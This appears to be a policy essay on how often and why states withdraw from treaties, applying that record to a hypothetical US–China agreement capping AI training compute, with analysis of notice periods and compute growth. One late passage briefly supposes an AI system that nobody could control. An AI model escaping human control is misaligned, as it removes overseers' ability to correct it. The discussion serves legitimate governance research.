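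Donald Trump disliked New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, but did not leave it in his first term. He reportedly criticized it to Vladimir Putin in their first phone call, in 2017. In 2020 his officials proposed a cap on all nuclear warheads and a freeze on making new ones, which Russia rejected. They also wanted China to join, but China refused unless the other two cut their arsenals to its level. Both countries kept to the treaty's limit on deployed warheads throughout this dispute, according to *Biden Administration Reengages with International Institutions and Agreements*. Joe Biden and Putin then agreed in their first call to extend the treaty for five years without conditions.

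Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, two years after agreeing to that extension. The treaty did not allow a longer one, so it expired in February 2026. It had lasted through three changes of president in Washington, and Putin, who had renewed it himself, did it the most damage. It also survived partly by luck, since Trump's administration might well have let it lapse if the original expiry date had fallen a month earlier.

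### How often states leave

Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) made the first large count of exits from multilateral treaties, using records from the UN and other organizations. Two later projects made their own counts. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) studied how withdrawal affects later cooperation, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) summarized a book on exits from formal international organizations.

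| Study | What it covers | Period | Ratifications | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer | Multilateral treaties registered with the UN | 1945–2004 | 32,021 | 1,547 |
| Schmidt | 2,579 multilateral treaties in the UN's published series | 1945–2010 | 74,255 | 1,430 |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 534 international organizations | 1914–2022 | – | 387 |

Withdrawals come to 4.8% of ratifications in Helfer's data and 1.9% in Schmidt's, so the rate depends a good deal on how a researcher counts. Both figures are low for periods of about 60 years. Helfer also found that 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost a member through withdrawal. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% for those concluded between 1945 and 1949, which may mean that states often use withdrawal to leave outdated agreements.

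These counts leave out much of what makes withdrawal controversial. Helfer excluded two-party treaties, although states leave them much more often, as well as treaties with no withdrawal clause and notices that a government canceled before they took effect. Of the five best-known agreements the United States has left since 2001, only the Paris Agreement clearly meets these criteria. The ABM and INF treaties began as two-party agreements, the Iran deal was not a treaty, and the WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause. Helfer's data also count a trivial exit the same as a momentous one.

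Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas built their list of withdrawals mainly from news archives, so it probably omits some that no newspaper covered. They found three or four withdrawals a year across all countries, with no increase in recent years. By some calculations, governments fail to carry out about 90% of their threats to leave. About half of the states that leave an organization later return, after its policies or their own politics change.

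One explanation is that states usually withdraw as a last attempt to bargain for changes. They are more likely to leave if their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or if they are losing power and expect their bargaining position to get worse. Populist and nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave. New governments could still matter under this explanation, because an election can shift a country's preferences suddenly, but most stay in nearly all the agreements they inherit.

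Even Trump's second administration seems to be staying in most intergovernmental organizations. The United States belongs to about 90 formal ones, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of them were on Trump's January 2026 list of 66 bodies to leave, among them a tropical timber organization and a study group on lead and zinc. Most of the other non-UN entries were forums, funds and programs. The count understates the change, because a few important exits can matter more than dozens of obscure memberships. The list also included the UN climate convention, and Trump had left the WHO separately.

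The most useful rate would be the number of exits divided by the number of new governments that had the chance to leave, but none of these totals gives it.

### Alliances after a change of leader

Research on military alliances comes closer to measuring the effect of a new government. A new leader does not always bring new interests to power. When John Major replaced Margaret Thatcher as Britain's prime minister in 1990, he relied on the same party and voters, whereas Tony Blair's victory in 1997 brought in different ones. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) collected data on leadership changes like Blair's and looked at whether states then kept their alliances.

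The study found that nondemocratic states were more likely to break an alliance when a leader with different supporters took power. Such a change had no clear effect in democracies, so their frequent changes of leader may not make them unreliable allies. A plausible reason for the difference is that a democracy's alliances usually need support from more than one party, while a dictator's alliance may mainly serve the group that keeps him in power.

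This is reassuring about alliances, but it is hard to know how far it applies to other agreements. Climate agreements and nuclear deals often divide parties in a way that alliances do not. Alliances have exceptions too. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, ended the defense treaty with Taiwan after succeeding a Republican, though a Republican, Richard Nixon, had begun the opening to Beijing that led to the termination.

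### New governments outside the United States

Several nondemocratic governments have behaved as the alliance study would predict. Iran's 1979 revolution led to withdrawals from the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance Iran had joined under the shah. More recently, soldiers took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and the Economic Community of West African States suspended all three countries, which then left and formed their own alliance. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see their departure as an effort to save face, so the withdrawals resulted as much from how the governments took power as from what they wanted.

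Democracies have also abandoned their predecessors' agreements. Canada's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, accepting a binding limit on emissions. Stephen Harper's Conservatives opposed the protocol and took office in 2006, but they did not give notice of withdrawal until December 2011, when they had a parliamentary majority and Canada was on course to miss its target badly. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, just before the target period ended. The change of government made withdrawal possible, but the approaching deadline probably explains the timing better. Harper's government also left three smaller organizations in the early 2010s, including the UN's tourism body, to save money.

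In December 2023, Britain's Conservative government signed a treaty with Rwanda under which it planned to send asylum seekers there. Labour had campaigned against the plan, and within days of winning the July 2024 election it announced that the plan would not go ahead. Because the treaty was bilateral, this reversal would not appear in the counts of multilateral exits.

A new government can also keep its country in an agreement that its predecessor planned to leave. The Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, gave notice in 2016 that the country would leave the International Criminal Court. He lost an election that December, and his successor canceled the notice before it took effect, much as Biden did with the US notice to leave the WHO.

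Governments outside the United States also abandon their predecessors' agreements, and Javier Milei's withdrawal of Argentina from the WHO is another recent example. Other countries have also left and rejoined the same organization repeatedly. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, came back in 1962, left in 1970 and returned in 1977. But the whaling exits mostly followed disputes over quotas and other whaling policy, whereas recent American reversals have followed elections. The United States left the UN's cultural organization, UNESCO, under Trump in 2018, rejoined under Biden in 2023 and is due to leave again on December 31, 2026. The party in power does not fully explain the country's moves in and out of UNESCO, since Ronald Reagan, a Republican, took it out in the 1980s and another Republican, George W. Bush, brought it back in 2003.

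American exits also matter more because of the country's size. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one withdrawal does not usually cause others, but that further exits are more likely when a powerful state leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight countries followed over the next five years, including France, Belgium and Denmark. Some of them may have left because they shared Britain's complaints, not because Britain had left.

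### Whether legal form makes an agreement last

In 2019 the legal scholar Julian Nyarko studied whether Article II treaties last longer than executive agreements, a question that matters to foreign governments negotiating with the United States. He used the State Department's published list of US agreements in force, with data covering agreements from 1982 to 2012. Nyarko treated an agreement that dropped off the list as having ended, and estimated the yearly chance of this with methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive.

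US treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko allowed for the president, the subject, the partner country and the degree of divided government in Washington.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that the study left out how long the parties had meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements are short on purpose. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements on sales of surplus farm goods, changing the products and amounts each time. The endings of these agreements would count as four failures, but the cooperation continued and probably worked better because the two sides could adjust it.

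A short-term agreement can make a promise easier to keep. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas for coffee-growing countries. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, but African countries with growing harvests did not want those shares fixed. A fixed end date let both groups accept the quotas, because each knew it could renegotiate them. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement.

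For a broader test, Koremenos used a random sample of 234 international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as crop prices, and to have an end date. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, raised a different problem with the data. The State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended, so it does not distinguish a US withdrawal from a partner's withdrawal, a planned expiry or replacement by a better agreement. New START, which expired in 2026, is treated the same as the INF Treaty, which the United States left in 2019. An agreement that the United States ignores can also stay on the list for decades.

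Even with perfect data, it would be hard to tell whether making an agreement a treaty causes it to last longer. If presidents send the Senate only agreements that both political parties like, treaties will last longer than other agreements even if the Senate's vote has no effect.

Swaine suggests that presidents sometimes submit an agreement to the Senate as an Article II treaty because they are confident of winning the vote, and that senators demand this for agreements they consider especially important. Some scholars think presidents take this harder route to show a foreign partner that the promise is serious, but Swaine found few cases in which the partner had insisted on Senate approval. Russia wanted the 2002 Moscow Treaty to be legally binding, but American senators demanded that it be an Article II treaty.

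To isolate the effect of the Senate's vote, a researcher would need similar agreements that took different forms for reasons unrelated to their political support, and such cases are hard to find. Nyarko was careful about claiming a causal effect. A foreign negotiator would probably do best to look for broad support in Congress. A two-thirds vote in the Senate is good evidence of that support, though the United States withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties despite such votes.

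### What leaving costs

Governments often justify withdrawal by saying it will save money or preserve their freedom of action. The losses are harder to see because they are largely agreements that other countries might have joined but did not. Schmidt tried to measure these losses by comparing the states that remain in a treaty after a withdrawal with states that never joined.

Schmidt examined 222 exits between 1945 and 2010. For the years before and after each exit, he compared how often treaty members and outsiders joined treaties that the withdrawing state had already joined. As a simplified example, suppose Canada leaves a treaty to which Norway belongs and Japan does not. If Norway goes from joining three of Canada's treaties a year to joining two, while Japan continues to join two, the exit seems to have reduced Norway's ratifications of such treaties by one a year. Schmidt included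 only the first state to leave each treaty so that later departures would not distort the result. He matched members with outsiders that had similar trade, political systems and past cooperation with the withdrawing state.

Over the seven years after a state left a treaty, the treaty's members joined an estimated 7.9% fewer treaties with that state than the comparison predicted. For a typical treaty with about 25 members, that means about 339 such ratifications in total instead of 368. The effect is real but fairly modest, and it does not suggest that leaving a treaty makes a state an outcast.

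Non-members did not noticeably change their behavior, even though withdrawals are public. This fits poorly with a simple theory of reputation, in which every government that hears of an exit trusts the withdrawing state less. Schmidt argues that members react more strongly because the withdrawing state ended a relationship with them and because they bear the practical consequences. Members' ratifications also did not fall before the exit, which suggests that withdrawal was not just a symptom of already worsening relations.

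The effect varied widely. It was stronger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members and when the treaty was the founding charter of an international organization. The US exits from the WHO and the Paris Agreement met most of these conditions. Withdrawals from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. Withdrawals from human rights and environmental treaties reduced it less, and some of that decline seemed to begin before the exit. This suggests that leaving a climate agreement would damage trade or security talks less than leaving an arms treaty would. But the data included only nine first exits from security treaties, too few to say much about arms control.

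The study also ends in 2010, before any of Trump's withdrawals. It leaves out two-party treaties and political commitments, and its data don't show when a government stays in a treaty but ignores it. Ratification counts are a crude measure of cooperation. A country deciding whether to join a treaty with 150 members is probably not thinking mainly about one of them, so some of the missing ratifications may have had little to do with the exit. Matching cannot remove every difference between members and outsiders, such as how much a treaty mattered to each.

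*International reputation and alliance portfolios* reports that states with unreliable allies hedge by signing more two-party alliances. An unreliable ally might therefore lose influence even if it keeps all its existing agreements, because its partners would depend on it less.

Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the agreement so that they can keep cooperating, but damages their negotiations with the withdrawing state on other subjects. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the WHO's members may have found it easier to conclude the Pandemic Agreement after the United States left the talks. They also find that organizations usually survive losing a member, though losing a founder makes collapse more likely.

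Leaving an agreement may affect public opinion mainly at home. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Arias concludes that US exits leave global public support for cooperation largely intact, but are likely to weaken Republican voters' support for the kinds of cooperation that Trump abandons. If so, each exit could make it harder for a later Republican president to stay in an agreement that a Democrat had rejoined.

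### Whether partners blame the leader or the country

A successor who wants to undo a withdrawal needs to know whether other governments will hold the withdrawal against the whole country. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, proposed that other governments need not do so. The theory uses the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two players both do well if they cooperate, but each does better by cheating while the other cooperates. Both have reason to cheat if they play only once, but the threat of future punishment can keep them cooperating if they play repeatedly.

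A government can harshly punish a country that cheats by never cooperating with it again. This threat is a strong deterrent, but a single act of cheating ruins the relationship forever. In McGillivray and Smith's version, the government refuses to cooperate with the leader who cheated but is willing to start afresh with the next one. The threat still deters leaders, and it gives citizens a reason to replace one who breaks promises. McGillivray and Smith open with a real example of this distinction between leader and country, President Bill Clinton's statement as NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999 that "We have no quarrel with the people of Yugoslavia."

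Some evidence supports the theory. In 2021 other governments welcomed Biden's return to the Paris Agreement, and Putin extended New START with him within days. In an older case, Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military arrangements in 1966, forcing the alliance to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. When de Gaulle told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that American troops had to leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations, but with little success.

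NATO members then joined fewer treaties with France than countries outside the alliance did. The gap lasted until around de Gaulle's death in 1970, and by 1972 it had closed. Schmidt reports a widespread belief at the time that NATO could simply wait for de Gaulle to go.

France may have been unusual, however. Across all the exits Schmidt studied, withdrawing states lost about as much cooperation on average whether or not they changed leaders within six years, which suggests that partners blame the country rather than the leader.

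This is the best direct evidence on the question, but it does not rule out a recovery under the right successor. The test counted any change of leader, even if the new leader belonged to the same party and supported the withdrawal, or arrived near the end of the six years with little time to change anything. A fairer test of McGillivray and Smith's idea would include only successors who publicly reversed the exit, but there may be too few for reliable statistics. Their theory is also about cheating, whereas most of the exits in Schmidt's data followed the treaty's own rules.

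During the nuclear talks of 2021 and 2022, Iran could worry about who would follow Biden without blaming him for Trump's withdrawal. When other governments forgive a country because its leader has changed, they regain trust only in what the new leader can deliver while in office, because voters can later bring back the old leader, as they did in 2024.

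## How far the record applies to an agreement on AI

The United States and China have no agreement limiting how powerful their AI systems may become. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping did agree that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Suppose they or their successors went much further, capping the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model and letting each country inspect the other's data centers.

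Researchers have already drafted agreements of this kind. The most detailed is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, slightly less than many near-frontier models of 2025 had used. It would also require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

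Checking compliance with such a cap may be feasible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that, with certain preparations, inspecting AI hardware would mostly raise problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved. But good inspections would not stop a government from openly leaving the agreement.

### A hostile government's first day

Such a government would have many chances to take office. Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last for decades, and a 20-year halt would span five US presidential inaugurations. Suppose that one of those presidents had campaigned against the accord. What the president could do on the first day would depend on its legal form:

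- If the accord were a political commitment, the president could renounce it, send the Chinese inspectors home and cancel any executive orders enforcing the cap, all without violating a treaty.
- If it were a sole executive agreement, the president could cancel the same orders, but the United States would still owe China compliance until the notice period ended.
- If Congress had approved it, the president could probably still give notice, though scholars disagree about this. Any statute enforcing the cap would stay in force until Congress repealed it.
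- If it were an Article II treaty, the president could give notice without asking the Senate, as presidents did with the ABM and INF treaties. Here too, any enforcing statute would survive.

The law that enforces an AI agreement might matter more than the agreement's form. The ABM and INF treaties restricted weapons that governments owned, whereas a compute cap would mainly restrict private companies. The United States would therefore probably need a law to enforce the cap and to let inspectors in. A president could decline to enforce that law, but a company that trained a banned model would risk prosecution under the next administration. Congress could also prohibit the president from withdrawing unilaterally, as it did for NATO in 2023, though no court has ruled on whether it can.

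The fastest way for a new US administration to leave a binding accord would be to accuse China of cheating. The United States suspended the INF Treaty with immediate effect after accusing Russia of violating it. China would find it hard to prove that it had no secret data center. The inspectors' records might help, but probably no court could settle the dispute.

A new leader in Beijing could abandon an agreement in the same ways. China has no competitive elections, but nondemocratic states have been more likely to break alliances when a leader with different supporters took power, so Xi's successor would also be a risk to it.

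### Withdrawal clauses in draft AI agreements

The published drafts of AI treaties mostly borrow their withdrawal clauses from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would let a state leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, and the state would have to say what those events were. The ABM Treaty had a nearly identical clause, which George W. Bush satisfied with a vague description of a 30-year trend.

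Scher and colleagues use the same supreme-interests wording but require twelve months' notice. During that year the departing state would have to ship abroad or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the other parties' supervision. Afterward, the others could sabotage or bomb its facilities given credible evidence that it was working toward superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same clause but would send the notice to a new international agency.

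Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. Finke considers a case in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave a member unable to respond in time. Finke would also end the agreement after five years unless the parties had settled the conditions for relaxing it or agreed on a two-year extension.

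| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Reason required | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM and INF treaties | Six months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events | None |
| Paris Agreement | One year | None | No notice in the first three years |
| Miotti | Six months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Extraordinary events | Removal or disabling of large chip clusters |
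| Finke | Four months | Extraordinary events | Five-year term |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their rule on chips goes beyond anything they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. A government that wanted to leave in order to train larger models is unlikely to spend the notice period destroying the chips it needs, and would more likely break the accord openly. The clause might still be useful, because it would settle in advance that a departing state had no right to keep the chips. But the threat of force behind it is much weaker against the United States or China than against a small country, since bombing a nuclear power's data centers could start a nuclear war.

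The same draft mentions some physical barriers to exit that are not in the text of the agreement itself. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. They could also put important data centers in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. A working shutdown switch, unlike a clause, would not depend on a later president's willingness to honor it. But it would also let a rival shut down machines that much of the economy might rely on, and a candidate hostile to the agreement could easily cite that as a reason to leave.

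Enforcing the cap through the chips themselves could also backfire. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), one side might secretly learn to bypass the restrictions on its chips and build a lead while the other was still working to unlock its own. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes another safeguard, AI agents that abide by the treaties their governments have signed. Such agents might refuse to help with a secret violation, but they would have no legal ground to refuse once the government had lawfully withdrawn.

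### What six or twelve months' notice is worth

Six months is a short time in missile defense, but AI develops faster. Growth in training compute gives some idea of how much can change in that time. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by a factor of *g*^(*n*/12) over *n* months.

Since 2020, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page that the research group last updated on November 5, 2026. Six months' notice is therefore worth growth of 5^(6/12), or about 2.2 times, and twelve months' notice is worth 5 times. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six for the yearly figure, which produces these ranges:

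| Notice period | Growth at 4× a year | At 5× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.8× |
| Six months | 2.0× | 2.2× | 2.4× |
| Twelve months | 4.0× | 5.0× | 6.0× |

These figures show how much the largest training runs would normally grow between the notice and the exit. In the best case, the remaining country uses the notice period to prepare for growth on that scale. But the departing country can prepare too, and it may have started planning before it gave notice.

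The formula also assumes that growth starts from the cap, which is probably wrong. A cap on training would not stop companies from buying chips to run existing models for their customers. After two years under a cap, a country might have enough hardware to jump most of the way to the level the old trend would have reached. At fivefold growth a year, that level is 25 times the starting point. The jump would probably be smaller, because companies would have less reason to expand and because the total power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year. It could still exceed any growth during the notice period.

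However, Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a country could not plan and finish a typical one during a one-year notice period. It would have to rely on existing chips or on data centers already under construction. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies leave much of the world's AI compute unused, and a government in a hurry could try to redirect some of it.

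The growth rate may fall. About a third of past growth came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects lengthening them to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, which leading companies may reach by about 2027. Long training runs would also give the other side more warning, if the departing country did not start one before its exit.

Better algorithms are the largest omission. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If both trends continued, effective compute would grow 15-fold in a year and almost fourfold in six months. Their draft restricts research as well as training because an agreement that capped only compute would leave researchers free to keep improving what a permitted training run could achieve.

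The age of the agreement also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If the leader stops at the outset and the follower does not, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to copy as the gap closes. If both pause, the gap in ability stays fixed, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly resumed after one year of a joint pause would need only 8.61 months to catch up. After two years it would need only 5.74, so it could catch up within a six-month notice period if the leader stayed paused.

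In Gan's main example, the accord stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months because the two countries need ever more monitoring to deter cheating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. The exact figures mean little, since Gan assumed without evidence how much each country values survival and control. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could break an accord within a single presidential term, before any change of government.

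### What earlier withdrawals suggest

Legal form has slowed past exits, such as the first US exit from the Paris Agreement, but has not prevented them. A state can also stop meeting its obligations while it is still formally a member, as the United States did at the WHO during its notice period in 2025. If a US president let companies exceed an AI agreement's compute cap during the notice period, China would have good grounds to suspend the agreement at once, and the rest of the notice period would protect nobody. Waiting periods would therefore work best if a domestic law also restrained the companies.

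An agreement can survive a member's exit only if the remaining members do not need the state that left. The Paris Agreement survived the American exits, but the ABM and INF treaties did not. A US–China accord would be much more like those two treaties. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each country would therefore have little reason to keep to the cap if the other left.

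Countries that supply chips might be able to change this. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and if it and the countries that make chip manufacturing equipment had joined the accord, they could stop supplying a country that left. A cutoff could seriously hurt China, but the threat is less believable against the United States, which sells Taiwan weapons for its defense and forced European companies out of Iran by threatening their American business. A country that was cut off would also keep the chips it already had.

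Benefits already delivered are hard to take back, so the order of steps matters. When Trump withdrew from the Iran deal, he could not recover the money Iran had already spent. In an AI accord, the United States might sell China advanced chips in return for inspections. A later president could stop the sales but not recover the chips, and China could not take back what inspectors had learned about its data centers. Each side would want the other to go first, so they would probably have to trade in small steps.

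Delivering benefits early also has a drawback, because a country that has received most of what it wanted has less to lose by leaving. The main benefit of a compute cap to each country is the other's restraint, which lasts only as long as the accord, so both have a continuing reason to stay. Negotiators might do better to spread other benefits over the life of the accord too.

Leaving an agreement is also easier when the president alone controls the means of carrying it out. Trump restored many of the sanctions on Iran by letting waivers lapse. Similarly, executive agencies grant export licenses for AI chips, so a new administration could end an exchange of chips for inspections by no longer approving sales. Congress could make this harder by writing the terms of the sales into law.

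But a president may need that discretion to respond to a violation. If China cheated two years into the pause in Gan's model, the United States would have less than six months to respond, and Congress might not act in time. Presidential discretion also made it easy for Joe Biden to rejoin the Paris Agreement. Congress could perhaps let the president halt chip sales only if inspectors reported a violation, though a president who distrusted the inspectors would resent this.

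### The case for an easy exit

A government may refuse to join an agreement that it cannot leave. Finke thinks this is especially likely with AI, because governments' views of its risks and benefits will probably change faster than their views on most other subjects. A country that no longer believes in the agreement but cannot lawfully leave it may cheat, whereas an open withdrawal at least warns the other members.

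A successor could have good reasons to leave. The other side might be cheating, and most critics of the INF withdrawal accepted that Russia was. A country outside the accord might be catching up. Finke's withdrawal clause, with its four-month notice period, addresses that danger, and Finke would omit the clause if no such country existed. Or researchers might have found reliable ways to make advanced AI safe, in which case a cap would deprive people of better medicine and faster economic growth for little benefit.

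The cap could also become outdated. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, after three years a permitted training run could produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the accord began. A new president could fairly say that the cap no longer restricted much. But this is a reason to lower the cap, and the drafts provide for that. Miotti would have the parties review it every year. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body change it, subject to a veto by a council that at first consists only of the United States and China.

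If one country could veto every change to a compute cap, the other could face the problem that ended the ABM Treaty, which George W. Bush left after Russia had rejected Bill Clinton's amendments. It would have to choose between an outdated agreement and none. A workable way to adjust the cap would give a skeptical new government the option of revising the agreement instead.

A fixed term offers another compromise, since a government can wait for the accord to expire instead of withdrawing. Finke's five-year term is longer than a US presidential term, so it would always include at least one inauguration, and a president who disliked the accord would have to wait at most five years. But companies expecting the accord to lapse could spend the last year or two preparing to expand, and they would know when to lobby against renewal.

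An easy exit seems more sensible for a modest first agreement, such as one to share information about dangerous models, than for a strict cap. A government that leaves an information-sharing agreement can return later with little harm done. With a strict cap, being able to adjust the terms seems more valuable than being able to leave quickly, though some governments might not join without both.

### Private companies and lasting gains

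Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, and they would have far more at stake in a compute cap than companies usually had in arms control. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Companies with that much invested could fund a candidate's campaign and supply arguments for withdrawing from the agreement.

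The companies would not necessarily all want to. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they favored slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. A company might also support a cap that restrained its competitors, particularly if it was ahead when the cap took effect. This was less uncertain with arms treaties, because a government that decided to comply mostly had to control its own armed forces.

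The other large difference is that leaving an AI agreement might have permanent effects. The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for 107 days in 2020 and 2021, and its absence did little lasting damage. At the current rate, the largest AI training runs grow to about 1.6 times their size in that time. If one of those runs produced a system that gave its owner a decisive military advantage, or that nobody could control, a later president could not undo the effects by rejoining.

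Nobody knows whether a short lead would be decisive. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower breaks a three-year pause at the start and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because it has more research capacity once it resumes. Gan's game nevertheless assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, since a country might be able to use it before either side reaches that level. If a temporary lead is worth little, a compute cap could survive a hostile president much as the Paris Agreement did, with the United States leaving and later rejoining, but even a year's notice of withdrawal might be too short if the lead is worth a great deal.
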